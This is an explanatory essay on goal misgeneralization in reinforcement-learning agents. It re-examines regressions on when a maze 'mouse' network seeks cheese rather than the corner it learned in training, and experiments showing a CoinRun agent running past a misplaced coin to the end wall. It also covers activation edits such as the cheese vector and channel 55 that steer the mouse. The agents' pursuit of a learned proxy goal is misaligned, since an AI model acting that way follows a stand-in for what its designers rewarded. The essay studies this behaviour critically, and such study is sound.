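If the mouse values the cheese 5% more than the corner, it should go to the cheese even when that path is up to 48 steps longer than the path to the corner. Only the two path distances enter the calculation. The mouse can't walk through walls, so cheese on the other side of a wall is no easier to reach than cheese the same number of steps away down a straight corridor.

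Two of the three features in the later regression, including the strongest, are straight-line distances. Mini and colleagues conclude that nearby cheese attracts the mouse partly because it looks close in the image. They call the pursuit of cheese "perceptually activated", meaning that it is triggered partly by what appears near the mouse in the image. The network receives the whole maze at every step, so the trigger is not the cheese coming into view.

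Across mazes with decision squares, the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so a network that responded only to path distance would still produce a strong relationship between straight-line distance and success. Showing that straight-line distance matters separately requires mazes where one distance is short and the other is long, or a regression that can separate their effects.

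### The objection about correlated distances

A reader of the first analysis objected that regression is a poor guide here because of multicollinearity. When two features carry nearly the same information, a regression can attribute most of the effect to either one, and small changes in the data can alter how the effect is split between them or even reverse a coefficient's sign.

The variance inflation factor is one measure of this overlap. It is how many times larger a coefficient's variance is because its feature overlaps with the others. Mini and colleagues treat values above 4 as a warning. Among the three features they kept, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of 1.05, so it barely overlaps with the others. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have factors of 4.64 and 4.66, which makes the standard error of each coefficient slightly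 more than twice what it would be without the overlap.

The problem was much worse in a regression with all six features that each beat the baseline alone. The distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right region both scored about 108. These two features are almost duplicates because the square lies inside the region.

The researchers replied by checking how stable the signs of the coefficients were. They fitted the six-feature regression to 2,000 random divisions of the data, and report that only the three features they kept had the same sign every time. The same three kept their signs in regressions on 200 random subsets of the six features. Mini and colleagues say their conclusions held in a second set of 10,000 mazes.

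Their published results are not entirely consistent. An earlier account of the random subsets reports that the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times, which might have come from regressions that also included a near-duplicate of that distance. In the paper's table for the six-feature regression, the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is +0.523, but in an earlier version of the table it is −0.523. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the paper lists this distance among the features that never changed sign, and its coefficient is negative in the final regression.

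The second set of mazes also produced a more serious problem for the claim about appearance. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not reduce accuracy in that set, and reduced it by only 0.7 points in the first. Each test used about 1,050 mazes, few enough that chance alone can easily shift accuracy by a point, although comparing regressions on the same mazes reduces this uncertainty.

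Removing both distances from the decision square to the cheese lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 77.3%. Removing only one lowers it very little, because the other can replace it. The data are therefore clear evidence that closeness to the cheese matters, but much weaker evidence about which measure of closeness matters.

Edited mazes provide better evidence about path distance. Mini and colleagues show two versions of a maze with the same straight-line distances. In one, the walls make the path to the cheese longer, and the mouse is far less likely to head for the cheese. Changing only the straight-line distance is harder, because moving the cheese or the walls usually changes the path too, and their attempts gave mixed results. They are confident that path distance influences the mouse, but more cautious about the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

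### The feature that the researchers rejected

The fourth feature in the first analysis was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. Its positive coefficient meant the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when it had to choose far from that region. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a choice near the corner is more like the choices the network made in training. When they used the feature alone, its coefficient was negative, as they expected, but it predicted the outcome no better than always guessing "cheese". They concluded that the positive sign was a statistical artefact.

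Mini and colleagues found that adding a fourth feature to their three could slightly improve accuracy, but the added feature then had the opposite sign from when it was used alone. They took this as further evidence that such features have no meaningful influence.

The geometry of the maze suggests a different interpretation for at least some of these features. Because the maze has no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square. The path distances therefore add up exactly:

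$$d(\text{cheese, corner}) = d(\text{cheese, decision square}) + d(\text{decision square, corner}).$$

In the six-feature regression, the path distance from the cheese to the top-right square has a coefficient of +1.142. The regression also includes the path distance from the cheese to the decision square, so the longer path adds only the stretch from the decision square to the corner. The positive coefficient therefore means that the mouse is more likely to get the cheese when that stretch is longer, as one would expect of the player that values both destinations and discounts the future.

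The change of sign also has a simple explanation. A long path from the cheese to the corner often means that the cheese is far from the decision square, which makes success less likely. Once the regression controls for that distance, only the distance from the decision square to the corner remains, and it can have the opposite effect.

This does not prove that the network responds to the length of the path to the corner. Longer paths are more common in larger mazes, which differ in other ways, and the researchers found that the gains in accuracy from extra features did not add up when they combined the features. But the change of sign by itself is weak evidence of an artefact. A better test would be to lengthen the path to the corner in an edited maze, leave the path to the cheese unchanged, and measure the probability of each move at the decision square.

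### The networks trained with other cheese regions

Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression for the networks from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each. The results support two of the features much better than the third.

| Feature | Negative | Zero | Positive | Range of coefficients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | 13 networks | 0 | 0 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
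| Path distance from decision square to cheese | 13 networks | 0 | 0 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 9 networks | 3 | 1 | −0.745 to +0.150 |

The distance from the cheese to the corner has the largest coefficient in every network except the 6×6. It is still large for the 15×15 network (−1.726), although that network trained with cheese spread over much more of the maze.

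The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has its largest effect, −0.745, in the 5×5 network, which Mini's group chose to study closely. It has no effect in the regression for the 3×3, 11×11 and 12×12 networks. The claim that cheese attracts the mouse by looking close therefore depends heavily on evidence from one network.

Even for the 5×5 network, the distance measure with the larger coefficient in magnitude depends on the sample. In the larger sample of 5,239 mazes, the coefficient was −0.577 for path distance and −0.516 for straight-line distance. In the smaller sample, it was −0.348 for path distance and −0.745 for straight-line distance. Coefficients of correlated features often shift like this, so their sizes are weak evidence of which distance the network uses.

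### Maps of success by cheese position

A regression with these features assumes that each extra unit of distance changes the odds by the same factor, but a map of success rates does not. The study of the 5×5 network also plotted how often the network found the cheese in 10,000 mazes with decision squares, based on how far left of and how far below the top-right corner the cheese was.

The mouse always found the cheese when the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 squares, where it had been during training. Success became less common farther from the corner, but the decline was not linear. The researchers grouped the positions into 5×5 patches to reduce noise. The patch with the fewest mazes had 35, so a 50% success rate there would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

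This map mixes the effect of the cheese's position with the effect of maze size. The cheese can be near the corner in a maze of any size, but 20 squares away only in a large one. So some of the decline could come from the longer, more complicated routes in large mazes.

Keeping the maze fixed avoids this problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained new networks in a similar maze game where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. They then fixed one wall layout and starting square, moved the cheese through 122 positions and recorded the average reward for each. Apart from chance, any difference in average reward is due to where the cheese was placed.

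Some of these networks collected the cheese from only part of the maze. The proportion of positions where the mouse succeeded grew as the researchers included more training levels with cheese away from the corner, or used training methods that selected such levels more often. So networks can fall anywhere between always going to the corner and always going to the cheese, as the 5×5 network does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made each map with only one of eight networks trained under the same conditions, so the shape of the successful area might differ in the others. Their networks also receive a simplified grid instead of a colour image, so the maps can't be taken to show how the older networks behave.

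A map of cheese positions keeps the mouse's starting square fixed and shows which cheese positions the mouse reaches, whereas a vector field keeps the cheese fixed and shows what the mouse would do from every starting square. Each point on the map belongs to a different level, so the edge of the successful area is not the boundary of a basin.

### Separating the level, the starting square and luck

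The level determines which attractors exist and where the boundary between them lies. The regressions measure this kind of influence. Every episode in them starts at the bottom left, so differences in outcome between mazes come from the levels and from chance.

Within one level, the starting square determines which side of the boundary the mouse begins on. In seed 59,195, a mouse that starts beside the cheese goes to the cheese, but one that starts three squares north of it goes to the corner, even though the network and maze are the same.

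The decision square is where the mouse joins the path between the cheese and the corner, so it depends on both the level and the starting square. The regressions suggest that a mouse joining the path closer to the cheese should be more likely to go to the cheese. But they compare decision squares in different mazes, and nobody has fitted them to different starting squares within the same maze. The vector fields support the prediction in the mazes where the mouse goes to the cheese only from nearby squares.

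Chance affects where the mouse settles because the mouse samples its moves in these episodes. The group also measured the unedited 5×5 network's move probabilities at the decision squares of 100 mazes, and the median probability of moving towards the cheese was 0.81. So in half of those mazes, the mouse had at least a 19% chance of doing something else on its first move from the decision square, though it might come back and choose again.

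Chance limits how accurate any prediction can be. If the mouse had an 80% chance of reaching the cheese in every maze, a researcher who knew everything about the level and the network could still predict only 80% of the outcomes correctly. The 17.6% of outcomes that the three-feature regression gets wrong reflect both chance and influences that the regression leaves out. One episode per maze isn't enough to determine how much each contributes.

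Playing each maze 100 times would separate the regression's real mistakes from chance outcomes. If the mouse reaches the cheese in 99 episodes, the outcome is nearly certain, and a regression that predicts the corner fails to account for something about the level. If it succeeds in 55, the outcome is close to a coin toss, and a wrong prediction for a single episode is almost no evidence against the regression. For this network it would be even better to calculate the hitting probability from the recorded move probabilities, which eliminates sampling error and covers every starting square at once.

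## Why the CoinRun agent ends up at the end wall

A CoinRun agent trained with the coin always beside the end wall usually goes to that wall even when the coin is elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* replicates this result.

The agent might stay at the end wall for either of two reasons. Its policy might steer it towards the wall and bring it back whenever it strays, or the policy might just move it right until something solid stops it. In ordinary levels these two policies can produce identical behavior, because the wall is as far right as the agent can go.

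### How a run can end

An episode ends when the runner touches the coin, dies or runs out of time. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues give the time limit as 1,000 steps, twice the limit in Maze (*CoinRun*, 2023). Reaching the end wall without the coin doesn't end the episode, so the runner stays in play there until the time limit, as does a runner stuck at an obstacle.

| What happens to the runner | What ends the episode | How Langosco and colleagues classify it |
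|---|---|---|
| It touches the coin | The touch | Success |
| It dies | The death | Failure of capability |
| It gets stuck at an obstacle | Usually the time limit | Failure of capability |
| It misses the coin and reaches the end wall | Usually the time limit | Goal misgeneralization |
| It is still on its way after 1,000 steps | The time limit | No separate category |

Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on training levels, where the coin is typically at the end, and goal misgeneralization on test levels, where the coin is at a random spot. The two rates therefore don't add up to a total failure rate for either kind of level.

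Some capability failures have nothing to do with the coin. The slides for Langosco and colleagues' conference talk show one that they produced by changing the contrast of the images the network received. Getting stuck is harder to separate from goal misgeneralization. An agent pressing against a crate it can't clear may be doing the same thing as an agent pressing against the end wall. Getting stuck at the crate counts as a lack of skill because there is more of the course ahead.

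### Touching the coin by accident

A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, just as a Maze mouse that ignores the cheese sometimes runs into it. How often the agent collects the coin is therefore poor evidence of whether it pursues the coin.

Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often the agent would touch the coin's position by accident. If the same network plays otherwise identical levels with visible and invisible coins, any difference in that rate beyond chance must come from its response to seeing the coin.

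Even the network trained only with coins at the end wall went to the end without getting the coin less often than the baseline predicts. Seeing the coin therefore seems to affect this agent somewhat, although it is usually described as ignoring the coin completely.

Deaths could explain part of the gap. An agent that dies before reaching the coin or the wall has missed the coin, but it does not count as a case of goal misgeneralization. Whether this matters depends on how the baseline treats such runs, which the paper doesn't specify.

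Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent in the same way as Langosco's group and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. They also wrote a simple script that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The script ignores the coin and everything else in the image, and it got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

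The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, because random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.6 points if the script played as many levels as the agent. But Armstrong and colleagues think the whole gap could plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more coins, so it has more chances to touch one by accident.

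The similar totals could also hide a large difference in behaviour, because a runner has to get as far as the coin before it can touch it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the trained agent gets as far as the coin in 95% of levels and the script does so in 75%. Given the totals, the trained agent would then touch 62% of the coins it reaches, and the script 74%. A skilled runner could therefore miss a larger share of the coins it reaches than an unskilled one, for example by jumping over them. A record of which coins each runner passed would show whether this happens.

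Making the coin invisible is the better test of whether the coin attracts the agent, because it leaves the agent's skill unchanged. The script differs from the trained agent in both skill and response to the coin, so comparing them mixes the two effects. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable either. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco's group, and that a member of that group confirmed that the baselines were different.

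### Jumping against the wall with the coin behind

Individual episodes provide clearer evidence than the totals. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent at the right-hand wall, jumping up and down indefinitely, with the coin visible on the ground behind it. An agent they had retrained to pursue coins went back and collected it in the same situation, so the coin is within reach from there.

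The jumping is consistent with a policy that mostly moves right and jumps right. At the end wall, the agent can't move any further right, so each jump only takes it up and down. It therefore keeps repeating a small set of states that differ in height and vertical speed.

The runner may fail to turn back partly because the coin was never behind it in training. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of a different CoinRun network, reports that coins never appear in the left half of the image, which is always centred on the runner. Once the runner passes a misplaced coin, the coin appears where it never did in training, and the policy had no reason to learn to go left for it.

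A sampled policy also has some chance of moving left from the wall, so the wall can be metastable at most. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about the policy's action probabilities there. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained their own CoinRun network and let it get help from a second, better-trained network whenever it was uncertain. They measured uncertainty in five ways, for instance by how low the highest action probability was, and tested each on 1,000 levels with the coin moved.

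The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the network was never trained on images of the wall without a coin, so its probabilities could be spread out there because training never adjusted them.

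A policy can be highly uncertain about its action and still stay at the wall. Moving right, jumping and doing nothing all keep the runner there, so dividing probability among them raises uncertainty without helping the runner leave. A policy that gives some of that probability to moving left will leave sooner. The uncertainty measures don't distinguish these two cases, but the probability of each action at the wall would, and so would the number of steps before runners left it.

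CoinRun agents also stop in places other than the end wall. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent stuck on the left side of a level, near some monsters and a coin. It approaches neither the monsters nor the coin, whereas the retrained agent jumps straight to the coin. The standard agent may have stopped because its tendency to go right and its tendency to avoid monsters cancelled each other out. If so, the policy itself causes the agent to stop there, much as the maze policy may cause some of the unexpected stops in mazes.

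### A wall that the runner can walk through

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the policy steers towards the end wall by leaving the wall visible but letting the agent walk through it. If the policy steered towards the wall, the agent should have stayed there or come back after passing through. Instead, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through.

A simple model shows why ordinary levels could not have revealed this. It treats the course as a row of positions and ignores the agent's speed, the obstacles and the coin. A drifting policy moves right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1 from every position. A returning policy does the same up to the wall, but beyond the wall the two probabilities are swapped.

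| | Drifting policy | Returning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Solid wall, after a long time | 89% of its time at the last place before the wall | 89% of its time at the last place before the wall |
| Permeable wall, first move at the wall | Goes through with probability 0.9 | Goes through with probability 0.9 |
| Permeable wall, afterwards | Advances 0.8 places per step on average | Spends 89% of its time at the two places on either side of the wall |

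With a solid wall, the policies behave identically because they differ only at places the runner can't reach, so no number of ordinary episodes could distinguish them. With a permeable wall, the runner goes through at first under both policies, but the returning policy soon brings it back. Under the drifting policy, a runner at the first place beyond the wall has only an 11% chance of ever returning to the last place before the wall.

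In this model, going through is weak evidence for drifting, and what the runner does afterwards matters more. Langosco and colleagues describe the runner as continuing to the right and show a typical episode in which it does, but they do not separately report how far each runner went or whether any came back later. A runner that stopped at the wall in 2.6% of cases would still go through 114 times in a row about one time in 20, so the 114 cases are compatible with occasional stops, though they rule out a policy that usually stops at the wall.

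The runner settles at the end of an ordinary level because the policy keeps moving it right until the solid wall stops it. When the wall is permeable, it keeps going. In the egg-tray picture, the runner is like a marble resting against a fence on a slope, rather than one sitting in a hollow, which would stay put without a fence.

The target set therefore depends on both the policy and the level. When Langosco and colleagues changed only the level, the same network no longer settled at the wall. The walls at the empty top-right corner of a maze may keep a mouse there in the same way.

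*Goal Misgeneralization* describes its replicated CoinRun agent as having a goal of reaching the end of the level, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the agent as having learned to "go to the end of the level". Both descriptions are accurate if "the end" means as far right as the level allows. If it means the place beside the end wall, where the coin used to be, the permeable-wall result contradicts them, at least for the network that Langosco's group tested.

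The experiment doesn't rule out that the policy responds to seeing the wall. Langosco and colleagues mention that the runner might be heading for "a tall, left-facing wall". The runner can approach the face of such a wall only by moving right, so a policy that heads for the wall and one that simply moves right would behave the same way until the runner reached it. Once the runner has passed through the wall, that face is behind it, and a network without memory might then keep moving right by default.

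A useful further test would be a mirrored level, where the runner starts at the right end and the coin and tall wall are at the left. A policy that always drifts right would press the runner against the right edge from the start, while one that responds to tall walls might take it left. However, the mirrored images would also be unfamiliar to the network.

### The critic gives its highest value just before the wall

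The network's other output is the critic's estimate. If accurate, it would depend on how likely the agent is to get the coin and how soon.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average output for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The average was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage. Each stage had only a fraction of the images, so the test could have missed a small effect, but any effect of the coin was much weaker than that of being near the end.

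In training, value should rise somewhat towards the end of the level, since the reward is closer and fewer hazards are left. The discount alone would raise an accurate estimate by only about 3.6% over 35 steps. The critic errs by giving the end a high value even when there is no coin there.

In the typical episode with a permeable wall, the critic's value peaked at around step 35, when the runner was just left of the wall, and fell as the runner went through. The actor therefore kept moving the runner away from the place the critic valued most. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the place beside the wall.

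This disagreement is possible because the critic affects the actor only during training. In the training levels, going right brought the runner closer to both the wall and the coin, so an actor that went right was compatible with a critic that assigned a high value beside the wall. The runner never went beyond the wall in training, so nothing corrected either output there.

The critic's value might seem useful for predicting where the CoinRun agent will settle, as a Lyapunov function is for a dynamical system. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls along every trajectory until the system reaches its resting state. Anyone who finds such a function can prove that the system settles there without following each trajectory.

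Since value should rise on the way to the coin, the natural candidate is the critic's value with its sign reversed. An accurate critic comes close to meeting the requirement on the training levels. If $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, and the next step brings no reward, then

$$V(s) = 0.999 \times \text{the average of } V \text{ over the possible next states}.$$

The average next value is therefore about 0.1% higher than the current one. This average includes possible outcomes in which the runner dies, which have a value of zero. In a single run, though, the value can fall when an enemy turns towards the runner or when the network makes an error. In one case that Hilton and colleagues found, the value briefly fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching runner for a saw.

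In test levels, the critic's value is highest just left of the wall, which would suggest that the runner stops there. With a permeable wall, the runner continues past that point even as the value falls. With a solid wall, it would stop there, but only because the wall blocks the way.

The runner's distance from the far right is a better guide. It shrinks as the runner approaches the wall and keeps shrinking if the runner can pass through the wall. Even this distance is not a strict Lyapunov function, because a runner sometimes waits or backs away from an obstacle, and a sampled policy sometimes moves left by chance.

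### What CoinRun networks respond to

The critic's value estimate does not depend on the coin, which is surprising because Hilton and colleagues found that a CoinRun network can detect coins. They trained their network on the original version of the game, which draws the runner's velocity on the image. The network had five convolutional layers and trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as the network of Langosco's group. It failed to complete about one level in 200.

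Hilton and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in the third convolutional layer and collected the image patches that activated each pattern most strongly. Some patterns responded to coins, saws, enemies or the ends of platforms, and one responded to long, left-facing walls. They then used attribution, which divides an output among the features that contributed to it, to see how patterns like these affected the critic's value estimate. Coins usually raised the estimate and enemies usually lowered it.

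Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every ordinary level, so training can't determine how much each should contribute to the network's value estimate. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Adding nothing for the coin and 2% for the wall would also give the same total in training.

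These possibilities differ only when someone moves the coin. Under the first, a coin in the middle of the course would raise the value by 1%, and the wall alone would also raise it by 1%. Under the second, the coin would raise it by 3% and the wall would lower it by 1%. Under the third, the coin would have no effect and the wall would raise it by 2%. The critic from Langosco's group behaves most like the third. The group also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the value, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They caution that the maps can't rule out some effect of the coin.

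The detectors may depend on context. Hilton and colleagues found a moment when the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall. The coin detector also responded strongly to the mark on the image that indicates the runner is moving right at full speed. In training, the runner would often have been moving this way when it approached a coin.

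An earlier account of the moved-coin experiments reports that Hilton's network also passed misplaced coins and continued to the end of the level. So a network can have a coin detector and still not go to coins. However, the altered levels also lacked the velocity marks present in this network's training levels, so the images were unfamiliar in more than the coin's position.

Most of this evidence concerns the critic, and attribution to the critic's value doesn't show what determines the agent's actions. Hilton and colleagues have better evidence about hazards, because they edited the network itself. When they removed the saw pattern, deaths from saws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The policy therefore uses that pattern to avoid saws. Making the saws invisible raised the figure to 32.20%, so the policy also has other ways of detecting them.

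Making the same edit to the coin pattern would show whether the coin affects the agent's path at all. If the agent touched misplaced coins just as often without the pattern, the pattern would matter little to the actor, even if it mattered to the critic. If it touched fewer, that would support the small effect Langosco's group found with the invisible coin.

Trinh and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that their own network's internal features don't represent the coin at all. They trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper decided whether the runner or the better-trained network should choose the action. One received the game image, and the other only the features from the runner's penultimate layer.

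| What the helper received | Steps with help when the coin was present | Steps with help when the coin was absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| The game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The runner's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the image asked for help only when the coin was present, while the one given the internal features tended to ask near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the features contain no information about the coin.

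The evidence does not fully support that inference. Many of the coins in the helpers' training levels were on ledges, so asking for help near ledges was a good strategy whether or not the features included information about the coin. The helpers may have had that information and not used it. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the same features whether a coin is visible.

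The result is also compatible with the coin detector that Hilton and colleagues found in a middle layer. Trinh and colleagues used a layer close to the output, and their network was trained differently. A network could detect coins in an earlier layer and discard the information later, since a coin that is always beside the wall adds little information once the network has detected the wall.

The amount of training also affects what a network responds to. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five CoinRun agents trained with different learning methods, each for 1 million steps on 10 levels. It uses maps of the image regions that influence the agents' outputs. Hilton and colleagues found that even networks trained on 100 levels relied on irrelevant background objects and completed only 62% to 64% of new levels. Maps from agents trained on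 10 levels are therefore weak evidence about the skilled agents that pass the coin and stop at the wall.

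## Changing where the mouse goes by editing the network

The regressions show which mazes tend to send the 5×5 mouse to the cheese, but not what inside the network produces the choice. To investigate this, Mini and colleagues kept the maze fixed and changed numbers inside the network as it ran. If changing one piece of information moves the boundary between the cheese's basin and the corner's, that information helps set the boundary.

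### The layer that the researchers edited

An activation is a number the network computes on the way from the image to the action probabilities. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every image. A convolutional network arranges its activations in channels. Each channel is a grid covering the whole image, with values that show how strongly one kind of local pattern appears at each place.

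All the edits that Mini and colleagues describe act on a single layer, which comes after 8 of the network's 15 convolutional layers. By then the network has reduced the 64×64 image to a 16×16 grid of cells. The layer has 128 channels, so it has 32,768 activations. The full maze grid is 25 squares wide, so each cell covers a patch about one and a half squares across.

The researchers run the network up to this layer, change some of the activations, and let the remaining layers compute the action probabilities as usual. Because they make the same edit at every step, the mouse's movement through the maze is still a Markov chain. A greedy mouse still settles on one or two squares, though perhaps different ones than without the edit.

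### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers make two images of one maze, with the mouse on its starting square in both. One image includes the cheese and the other does not. They run the network on each image and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is what they call the cheese vector:

$$V = A(\text{cheese},\ \text{start}) - A(\text{no cheese},\ \text{start}).$$

Here $A$ stands for all 32,768 activations. The mouse then plays the maze with the cheese in it while the researchers subtract $V$ from the activations at every step.

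Over 100 mazes, the edit lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the corner rose substantially, and the probability of doing anything else hardly changed. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the edit did more than disturb the network.

When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting $V$ leaves exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, so the mouse must act as if the cheese were missing. On other squares, the mouse's position changes the activations, so the subtraction was not guaranteed to work.

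The convolutional design helps explain why it often did. By this layer, the cheese and the mouse can each affect at most a patch of about 10×10 cells in each channel. If the two patches don't overlap, the cheese makes the same difference to the activations wherever the mouse is, and subtracting $V$ removes that difference exactly. But the mouse and the cheese must be about 16 squares apart, horizontally or vertically, to rule out overlap. At shorter distances, the subtraction is only an approximation.

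Mini and colleagues compared the edited mouse with an unedited mouse in the same maze without cheese. The two vector fields were practically identical in seeds 0 and 12. They differed in seed 7, a 5×5 maze where the mouse is never far from the cheese.

A cheese vector from one maze also works in another maze if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position in the image. The vector from seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place. It had no effect in seed 3. The vector therefore seems to remove the information that cheese is at a particular place, rather than a general tendency to seek cheese.

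If the mouse now ignores the cheese completely, the cheese remains an attractor only for squares from which the mouse would run into it by accident. In a typical maze, the boundary moves from the corner's side of the decision square to the cheese's side, so a mouse from the usual start no longer ends up at the cheese.

The choice of images matters for this method. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) tried to steer a different, much smaller network, which could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. They subtracted the average activations along one route from those along the other. Adding the resulting vector barely changed the probability of taking the upper route, which was 0.43 without the edit and 0.41 with it. Both routes start from the same image at the fork, so the activations there are identical and their difference is zero. The vector therefore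 reflected only what the network computed after it had chosen a route.

The cheese vector avoids this problem because its two images differ before the mouse makes any move, but the researcher must be able to add or remove something in the image. Poupart and colleagues avoided the problem differently. They calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the probability of each action, and weighted the results by the reward that followed. Adding the resulting vector raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82. They caution that a vector's effect on behaviour isn't enough to establish what the vector means.

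An edit can also change as the agent moves. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a second policy chooses a new edit at every step for a group of robots whose original policy stays fixed. The cheese vector, by contrast, is the same on every square, so its effect on the basins is easier to interpret.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers looked through the 128 channels while moving the cheese around a maze. In 11 of them, a patch of high activations moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, activations are usually around 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere.

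A channel can follow the cheese without affecting the mouse. To find out whether these 11 do, Mini and colleagues used resampling, which replaces some of the activations with values from another maze:

1. They choose a second maze with different walls.
2. They run the network on it and save the activations of the 11 channels.
3. They run the network on the original maze, but overwrite those 11 channels with the saved values.
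4. They let the later layers finish and compare the action probabilities with the original ones.

If the channels carry only the cheese's location, swapping in values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels influence the choice of branch, mostly through the cheese's location. They also seem to carry other information, since otherwise the 11% should have been close to zero.

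Even a perfect swap would not change the action in every maze, so the 40% should not be judged against 100%. The new location may lie along the same branch as the old one, or it may be a place where the mouse would ignore real cheese. When the researchers used values from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead.

A second test measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. It also included 11 channels chosen at random from the rest.

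| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the channels that follow the cheese had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed. The differences are small, partly because most squares lie in corridors where the mouse has no real choice. Even so, Mini and colleagues describe the result as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the 11 channels carried only the cheese's location. They suspect that choosing channels by eye led them to pick ones with an unusually large influence on the mouse, which would raise both figures in the first row.

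Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also examined the channels of a maze network trained by Langosco's group. In one intermediate layer, they found several channels that picked out the mouse but none that picked out the cheese. They suggest that this might be due to goal misgeneralization, or that the network might identify the cheese only in deeper layers. They don't specify which of the 15 networks they used. The lack of a cheese channel would be unsurprising in the 1×1 network, which could earn its reward by going to the corner.

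### Making a new destination with one activation

If channel 55 marks the cheese's location, a high value elsewhere in the channel might attract the mouse to an empty square. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

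In some mazes the edit didn't change the mouse's most probable path, and in others the mouse went to the top right instead of the chosen place.

To measure how well the edit works, the researchers used the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path, which they call the normalized path probability. For a square $t$ moves from the start, this is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \sqrt[t]{\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\cdots\pi(a_{t-1} \mid s_{t-1})},$$

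where $s_0, s_1, \ldots$ are the squares along the direct path and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of making the correct move from square $s_i$.

The researchers removed the cheese from 100 mazes and tried to steer the mouse to each free square in turn. On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. If the mouse had the same probability of making the right move at every step of a 20-move path, these scores would mean that it followed the whole path without a mistake about once in 6,000 attempts with the single-channel edit and once in 1,400 with the 11-channel edit.

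A path can score high even if the mouse almost always takes the wrong branch at an important fork. Suppose a path has 20 moves, and the mouse makes 19 of them with probability 0.95 but takes the correct branch at a fork with probability only 0.02. The path still scores 0.78, well above both averages. The hitting probability of the target would be more informative for a question about basins.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also responds to cheese in ways that don't pass through the 11 channels. Spreading the edit over several channels worked better than making a stronger edit to one, so the network doesn't depend on any single channel to find the cheese.

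The edit succeeds less often when the target is farther from the direct path between the starting square and the top-right corner. The unedited mouse is also less likely to go to squares far from that path, which explains part of the decline. To allow for this, the researchers divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so on average the edit helped even where it rarely succeeded.

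The paper reports that the edit becomes less effective in larger mazes, but Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had earlier written that the mouse tends to be harder to redirect in smaller ones. The paper's claim is based on path probabilities and Turner's on watching examples, so the disagreement may partly come from different ideas of success.

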